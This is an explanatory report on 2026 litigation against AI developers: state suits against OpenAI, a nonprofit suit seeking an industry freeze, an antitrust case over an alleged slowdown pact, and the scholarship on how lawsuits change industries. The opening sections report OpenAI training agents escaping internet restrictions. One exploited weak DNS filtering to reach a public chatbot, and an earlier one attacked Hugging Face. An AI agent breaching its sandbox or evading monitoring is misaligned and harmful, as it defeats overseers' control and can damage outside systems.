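OpenAI announced on Friday 25 September that it was pausing its training. Uthmeier filed Florida's motion for outside oversight the following Monday, too late to have caused the pause. Claims Journal's article could give the opposite impression because it mentions the motion first. The June complaint did come before the pause, but OpenAI gave a different reason for stopping.

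According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), by the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, the agent was supposed to be looking up information on 20 September when it exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI decided not to restart that run and to begin a new one with more measures to keep the model on task.

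The pause covered training the latest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer API kept operating. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to need to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

OpenAI therefore set the condition and would decide when the condition was met. Florida's motion would take that decision away from the company. It is unclear whether the pause has ended. The release of a new model would not show that it had, since OpenAI could have trained the model before September.

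This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In an August statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new precautions included better-isolated test environments and more monitoring. OpenAI expected them to increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20 percent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

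About a month later, another agent got past the restrictions. The freeze plaintiffs can cite this as evidence that careful testing, the milder remedy many of their critics prefer, is unreliable. OpenAI can answer that its own software caught the agent within minutes in September, whereas in July the company learned of the attack from the victim, days later. Both points seem fair, because the second escape did far less damage but happened when OpenAI had strong reason to prevent it.

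### Eight more states

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. The states coordinated, but each filed its own case in its own courts, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) contrasts the group with the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

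The suits rest on state consumer protection laws. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking. They say ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI knew of these risks and misled the public about them.

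The states also brought up the escaped agents, which one state called "cyberhacking agents". According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), Idaho's complaint lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms to the public. The nonprofits in San Francisco make much the same claim, but it may have more political influence coming from a conservative state.

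All eight seek money, in penalties or damages, and changes to ChatGPT. Some also seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. This resembles the nonprofits' second order, which would stop AI systems from running AI research, except that OpenAI could avoid the restriction by passing a test. The restriction's effect would depend largely on how a judge wrote that test. Researchers have no agreed way to demonstrate alignment, so a strict test could work as a ban, while OpenAI might pass a loose one with an evaluation it designed itself.

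OpenAI points to the parental controls and other protections in ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August. It also says its review of misbehaving models has found nothing close to the July attack. Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before August. If so, that would help OpenAI resist an order about its future conduct, but not avoid penalties for past conduct. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, said in October that some of the new protections do not work as intended.

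OpenAI faces eight separate cases, so a win in Iowa would not end the case in Idaho. The company has to keep winning or settle. The suits are also awkward for the Trump administration. When asked about AI in September, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But if the Justice Department supported OpenAI as it supported xAI against Colorado, it would mostly be opposing Republican officials.

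### What a state can do that a nonprofit cannot

An attorney general does not have to show a loss to sue. Uthmeier only had to state that he had investigated and determined that suing served the public interest, so he does not need to prove how much time his staff spent on OpenAI.

**Penalties.** Florida can collect up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including those where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair. The total depends on what counts as one violation. Uthmeier says ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including tens of thousands of children under 13. Counting one violation for each of 30,000 children would make the maximum $300 million, and counting one for each of two million users would make it $20 billion. California's limit under the UCL is lower, at $2,500 per violation, but the state has more people. The nonprofits cannot collect penalties.

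A state can compel a company to produce documents before suing it, but a nonprofit has to sue first. Florida has also opened a criminal investigation. The state's Attorney General said in a June press release that it began after prosecutors read the conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors can use the investigation to seek evidence even if the civil case stalls.

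The nuisance statute Uthmeier relies on lets a court grant a temporary injunction without a bond, whereas the nonprofits might have to post one.

A state can settle on behalf of its whole public. Meta's agreement in August was very valuable to the company because it resolved claims by nearly every state at once. If OpenAI settled with the four nonprofits, another group or a state could still sue. OpenAI therefore has less reason to settle with them than with a state, whatever it thinks of their case.

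Attorneys general are elected and choose their own priorities. Uthmeier could accept strong protections for teenagers and drop his request about new models. That might be good for Florida's parents, but it would do nothing about loss of control of AI. None of the ten states has asked for what the nonprofits want, which is a halt at all five companies with no test the companies could pass to end it.

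### What a Florida ruling would mean in San Francisco

A Florida trial judge's decision would not bind California courts, but a San Francisco judge might find it useful because the two states' tests for unfair business practices overlap. Florida courts ask whether a practice offends public policy, is unethical or substantially injures consumers, and some California courts use nearly the same wording. Uthmeier also argues his case under the Federal Trade Commission's test, which other California courts have adopted.

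If a Florida court found after a full trial that OpenAI had tested its agents recklessly, the nonprofits would still have to prove the recklessness in their own case, though they could use any evidence that had become public. Some states let a new plaintiff hold a company to such a finding without proving it again, but Florida generally allows this only between the same parties. A California court would follow Florida's rule in deciding what effect the judgment has. The judgment would not bind Google, Meta, Anthropic or SpaceX, which would have had no chance to defend themselves in the Florida case.

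If Uthmeier wins his temporary injunction, the nonprofits could cite it as a workable court order restricting AI development. OpenAI could use the same order against them by arguing that a judge who considered the July attack found independent guardrails sufficient. A loss for Florida would affect other cases only to the extent that the court's reasons applied to them. A ruling that the motion went beyond the June complaint would do little for the AI companies, but they would cite a ruling that the First Amendment protects model development.

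California's own case against OpenAI should matter more. Bonta relies on the same nuisance law as the nonprofits, so an appeals court ruling on what that law requires of an AI developer would bind the judge in the freeze suit.

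## How lawsuits change industries outside the courtroom

Lawsuits can change an industry without a final ruling because they uncover documents, attract reporters, worry investors and insurers, and give politicians a reason to act. R.J. Reynolds dropped Joe Camel before a lawsuit over the character reached trial, and drug companies paid billions of dollars over opioid claims that several courts had rejected. The freeze plaintiffs may well gain more from these indirect effects than from a judgment. Scholars have long disagreed about how large such effects usually are.

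### Whether courts can bring about reform

The best-known sceptic, the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg, argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that achieving significant reform through American courts is nearly impossible. One of his main examples is school segregation, which the US Supreme Court declared unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Almost ten years later, only about 1 percent of Black children in the South went to school with white children. The figure rose quickly only after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let federal officials withhold money from segregated schools.

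Dixon (2024), in *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts*, a review of the third edition of Rosenberg's book, lists the three constraints Rosenberg sees on courts. Judges work within rights the law already recognises, they are not fully independent of the other branches of government, and they have few tools for developing and carrying out policies. Rosenberg thinks a ruling can still take effect if others reward people who comply or punish those who don't, if the market can put it into practice, or if it gives cover to people who were willing to act but needed an excuse.

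AI fits that last condition unusually well. Several AI executives have said they favour a slowdown, and more than one has blamed competition for the pace of development. If they mean it, a court order would give them a good excuse to slow down.

Rosenberg's critics say he overlooks the indirect effects of lawsuits, such as making people aware of a grievance and getting them to organise. He looked for these effects in media coverage and public attention, and found little. Dixon suggests that his measures may miss what happens on social media. She also notes that nobody can observe what would have happened without the court, which is a harder problem.

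Two law professors went further than most of the critics and argued that even a defeat can help a movement. *Winning Through Losing* (NeJaime, 2011) examines *Bowers v. Hardwick*, the 1986 case in which the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's sodomy law. Gay rights groups used anger at the decision to raise money and recruit members, and shifted their efforts to the states. At least 21 state advocacy organisations formed before the Supreme Court overruled *Bowers* in 2003. Eleven states decriminalised sodomy in those years, eight of them through their own courts.

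The main example in *The Upside of Losing* (Depoorter, 2013) is *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), in which Connecticut homeowners failed to stop a city from taking their houses for private redevelopment. The ruling outraged people on the left and the right, and within five years 43 states had changed their laws to restrict such takings. Depoorter thinks a judge who defers to lawmakers can help a campaign, because the public then knows whom to blame.

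These examples show that a loss can lead to reform, but not how often it does, because both authors started with defeats that people remember, and most failed lawsuits are quickly forgotten. Depoorter also cites the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who considers many of the laws passed after *Kelo* ineffective and largely symbolic.

Depoorter's advice to campaigners is to weigh the political benefits of losing against the cost of a bad precedent. Suppose *p* is the chance of winning, *W* the value of a win, *M* the support gained from a defeat, *L* the damage from the precedent and *K* the cost of the case. Suing is then worthwhile if

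*pW* + (1 − *p*)(*M* − *L*) > *K*.

If the plaintiffs have a 5 percent chance of a win worth 100 points, the possibility of winning adds only 5 points to the expected value of suing. The 95 percent chance of losing adds 9.5 points if a defeat does 10 points more good than harm, and subtracts 9.5 if it does 10 points more harm than good. For a long shot like the freeze, the decision to sue therefore depends mostly on what happens after a loss.

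The freeze suit lacks a sympathetic loser, one of the things that made *Kelo* so effective. Susette Kelo was about to lose her pink cottage. If a judge dismissed the freeze suit because four nonprofits had not lost enough staff time, the story would be much harder to tell on television. But the suit largely avoids the conflict Depoorter worries about, in which campaigners sacrifice a client's interests to a cause, because the campaigners are the plaintiffs.

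### Documents and publicity

The best-documented indirect effect of lawsuits is the release of information. Wagner (2006) argues in *When All Else Fails* that regulators are not always better than courts at making products safe. When a manufacturer conceals the information needed to judge a product, she writes, suing may be the only way to get it. The Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation, adds that regulators can then use what the lawyers find. The tobacco papers and Meta's internal research both fit this account.

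Lawsuits are less likely to reveal hidden risks in AI than in those other industries, because AI developers already publish a good deal about their risks, partly to comply with California's SB 53. Anthropic, for example, says publicly that it considers its technology dangerous.

Discovery could reveal the material behind the published summaries. If a developer reports that a model tried to escape in three tests, lawyers could find out whether the developer ran thirty tests or thirty thousand, and which results it left out. They could also ask what each company's most capable unreleased system could do on 12 November. The requested order depends on this, and companies usually keep it secret. These are predictions, since no court has yet ordered any of the five companies to hand over such material in the freeze suit.

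Documents given to the other side in a lawsuit can also stay secret. Judges routinely let companies mark trade secrets as confidential, and AI companies would have a stronger claim to secrecy than a cigarette maker with forty-year-old memos. Instructions for getting a model to attack a server should probably stay sealed in any case. The Minnesota tobacco papers became public partly because the state insisted on releasing them when it settled.

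In California, a demurrer does not automatically stop discovery, which helps the plaintiffs a little because they can request documents before the judge decides whether the claim is valid. The companies will ask the judge to postpone those requests, and in a complex case the judge may agree.

The suit has received publicity, even in Claims Journal, whose readers handle insurance claims, but publicity doesn't show that the suit changed opinions. To show that, a pollster would need to compare attitudes before and after 12 November and separate the suit's effect from that of the year's other AI news, which would be very difficult.

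### What lawsuits cost investors

Investors' reactions to lawsuits have been measured better. Misato Sato and colleagues at the London School of Economics studied 108 climate cases filed between 2005 and 2021 against companies listed in the United States and Europe. Using a method called an event study, they compared each company's value after a filing or ruling with the value they would otherwise have expected, and treated the difference as the market's reaction to the news.

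Jessop (2023) reported the results for Reuters. On average, a filing or an unfavourable ruling reduced a company's value by 0.41 percent.

| Companies | Event | Average change in value |
|---|---|---|
| All in the study | Filing or unfavourable ruling | −0.41% |
| Largest emitters in energy, utilities and mining | Filing | −0.57% |
| Largest emitters in energy, utilities and mining | Unfavourable ruling | −1.5% |
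| Others | Filing or unfavourable ruling | No statistically significant change |

The reaction was larger when a case used a new legal argument or was the first of its kind in a jurisdiction. According to JD Supra, an unfavourable decision cost shareholders $360 million on average, though the researchers said very large companies may have skewed their averages.

The researchers concluded that the lawsuits caused the falls. That is plausible for the group, but the method reveals little about any single case. Suppose a share price typically strays 1.5 percent from its expected value in a day for unrelated reasons. Over 100 independent events, the uncertainty in the average shrinks to about 0.15 percent, so a fall of 0.41 percent stands out. In a single case, a fall of that size would be indistinguishable from ordinary daily movement. Any claim to see the effect of the freeze suit in Google's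 or Meta's share price on 12 November is therefore doubtful.

It is also unclear which row of the table an AI company belongs in. The freeze suit uses a new argument and threatens the defendants' main plans, which suggests a larger market reaction. But the reaction could be smaller because investors may think the suit has almost no chance, and because Google and Meta still make most of their money from advertising. Even a fall of 1.5 percent would not persuade a company to abandon its next model if it expected that model to be worth far more than the loss.

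### What insurers will not cover

Insurers can affect a company sooner than a judge can, by raising prices or refusing to cover certain losses. Anthropic disclosed in the October filing for its share sale that insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that insuring its directors was becoming more expensive (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It had also given some indemnities without a cap, promising to cover certain losses of other parties however large they became.

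In that filing and its November amendment, Anthropic also warned that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. Anthropic wrote at unusual length about what could go wrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of the same section when Meta went public. Anthropic also told investors that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

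Anthropic first filed the document more than two weeks before the nonprofits sued, so the freeze suit did not cause any of this. The filing influenced the complaint instead.

The usual case for relying on lawsuits, that a company will take care to avoid accidents it expects to pay for, fails when the damage is greater than everything the company owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but shareholders can lose only the value of the company, so their expected loss is $5 billion. They have no financial reason to spend $20 billion to remove the risk, although everyone else would want them to. Insurance could narrow that gap if an insurer charged for the full risk, but Anthropic warns that perhaps none can.

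This is a reasonable argument for stopping a danger in advance rather than collecting damages afterwards, but it isn't a reason to prefer a freeze to compulsory testing. Congress responded to the same problem very differently in 1957. Private insurers could not fully cover a nuclear accident, so it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what the nuclear industry would have to pay. AI companies could ask for a similar cap.

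### Changes companies make on their own

A company facing a lawsuit often has good reason to fix the problem before anyone orders it to. The fix may persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary, and California's rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove fault. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that the threat of liability makes manufacturers act at once, while regulators can take years. It cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* article which noted that official action on drug labels often comes several years after the evidence is available.

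*Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, is less encouraging. It finds that liability sometimes leads to new safety measures but often does not, because courts make unpredictable awards and handle uncertainty badly. It argues that the problem is worst for new products with uncertain risks. AI is new and its risks are very uncertain, so this criticism applies to it more than to lead paint or cigarettes, whose dangers doctors had documented for years.

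Researchers can rarely prove that a lawsuit caused a particular change. The best evidence is an admission like the one Reynolds made about Joe Camel. Without one, they can check whether the company acted after the plaintiffs sued, whether the change matched the complaint, and whether similar companies that nobody had sued did the same thing. OpenAI's September pause fails the first test for the freeze suit because it came seven weeks before the suit. The third test will be hard to apply to anything the defendants do next, because the nonprofits sued most of the companies that would have been obvious comparisons.

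### Pressure on legislators

Lawsuits can push legislators to act in two ways. A defeat in court may convince voters that the law needs changing, as in *Kelo*. Or an industry may accept a statute to escape the threat of litigation. Depoorter cites research by the political scientist Michael McCann, who found that equal pay campaigners used the threat of lawsuits in this way.

The *Kelo* route works only if legislators are able and willing to act. Restricting the seizure of homes was popular and cost most states little, while a limit on AI development would face well-funded opposition. NeJaime similarly pointed out in 2011 that same-sex marriage campaigners who lost in court could not simply ask the legislature for help in states where voters had written a ban into the constitution.

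Nothing of that kind stops lawmakers from regulating AI. If a San Francisco judge abstained because the question belongs to the legislature, the plaintiffs could take the opinion to California legislators, who have already passed two bills on catastrophic AI risk. They would have a harder time persuading the White House. President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

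The state lawsuits against OpenAI probably put more pressure on Congress than the freeze suit does. A company facing ten states, each with its own demands, has a reason to want one federal rule. But it may ask for a weak one that overrides the states.

### How a suit can backfire

The most obvious danger is a bad precedent. If the freeze plaintiffs lose before the trial judge and stop there, they do little legal damage, because a California trial court's ruling binds no other court. If they appeal and lose, a published opinion would bind trial judges across the state. If the appeals court read the Aetna decision narrowly in that opinion, other nonprofits would find it harder to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. If it held that public nuisance law doesn't apply to AI development at all, it could hurt California's own case against OpenAI, which rests on better facts.

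Defendants who face many lawsuits tend to settle those they expect to lose and fight those they expect to win, so judges end up writing opinions mostly about the plaintiffs' weaker cases. OpenAI, for example, has good reason to fight a request to freeze the whole industry and to quietly settle a claim by the owner of a hacked server.

An industry that feels threatened by lawsuits may also ask Congress for immunity, even if the plaintiffs aren't winning. Gun manufacturers got this protection although most of the cities' suits against them had failed or stalled.

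Voters can turn against a lawsuit, sometimes because it succeeded. In May 2008 the California Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry, and that November the state's voters passed Proposition 8 to ban such marriages. Voters had already narrowed the Unfair Competition Law itself with Proposition 64. A freeze that denied millions of people a product they expected could provoke another ballot measure. Judges' attitudes are harder to gauge, but the judge who told worried plaintiffs that they were not at a "town hall meeting" was plainly irritated. The next group with a better claim may meet the same impatience.

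### The September antitrust suit

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal district court that covers San Francisco. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They say the four companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and that customers will get less for their money as a result. They want an injunction and triple damages (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

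The plaintiffs base the case almost entirely on what executives said in public. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. He wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver from antitrust law. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably that day. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for a waiver. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

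The subscribers object only to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also accept that companies may lobby for regulation or an antitrust exemption, and they do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The subscribers' biggest problem is proving that an agreement exists. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior by competitors does not by itself prove they conspired. Four executives who endorse an idea on the same day may just be taking part in a debate, and companies can work together on safety without agreeing to delay anything. The subscribers must also show that the agreement slowed progress and that the delay harmed them. Lehane's statement is their best evidence,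 because it concerns joint work that was already happening.

If there was an agreement, good intentions may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. One of the experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said that decision might prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but thought guidance from regulators would help.

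AI companies seem unlikely to get an antitrust exemption for now. They asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad one, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from newcomers. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

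Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves AI companies more room to work together on safety than the antitrust debate suggests. Some of the Chamber's experts mentioned business review letters, in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure the companies, but private customers could still sue.

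Together, the two lawsuits give executives a strong incentive to keep quiet about AI's risks. The nonprofits quote the executives' warnings as evidence that the technology is dangerous, and the subscribers quote their proposals for dealing with the danger as evidence of a conspiracy. A cautious lawyer would advise the executives to stop making both warnings and proposals. The public would then be less informed, since much of what it knows about the risks comes from the people building the systems.

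### Whether a court order could replace an agreement

The antitrust suit suggests an argument for the freeze. If rivals are not allowed to agree to slow down, and none will slow down alone, a judge could order them all to do it at once. Each company would then be obeying the court instead of cooperating with its competitors.

The argument is sound for an order that the companies oppose. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that Berkeley's rent control was illegal price-fixing. The Supreme Court rejected this because the city had imposed the limits on them, and people who obey the same law have not made an agreement by doing so. Courts should treat a contested injunction the same way, though *Fisher* involved a local law, not a court order.

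The argument is much weaker for a settlement, which is how most of the industry cases in earlier decades ended. If the five companies negotiated a joint slowdown with the nonprofits, that would be an agreement, and a judge's approval would not automatically make it legal. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that drug companies could violate antitrust law by settling a patent case on terms that kept a cheaper product off the market. Subscribers like those in *Buist* could make the same claim about a deal that kept better AI models off the market, especially if the companies had barely defended themselves.

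Terms that become stricter when rivals accept them, like those in Meta's settlement, would need particular care because they make each company's conduct depend on its competitors' conduct. The subscribers are complaining about that kind of link.

An AI company would be safer settling with a state than with the four nonprofits suing for a freeze. After the 1998 tobacco settlement, a cigarette wholesaler claimed that the deal had created a cartel. In *A.D. Bedell v. Philip Morris* (2001), a federal appeals court agreed that the wholesaler had described an antitrust violation, but held that the companies were immune because they had been dealing with governments. A settlement with the nonprofits wouldn't provide that immunity. An AI company that wanted a legally binding slowdown would therefore have good reason to negotiate with California's attorney general and fight the freeze suit.
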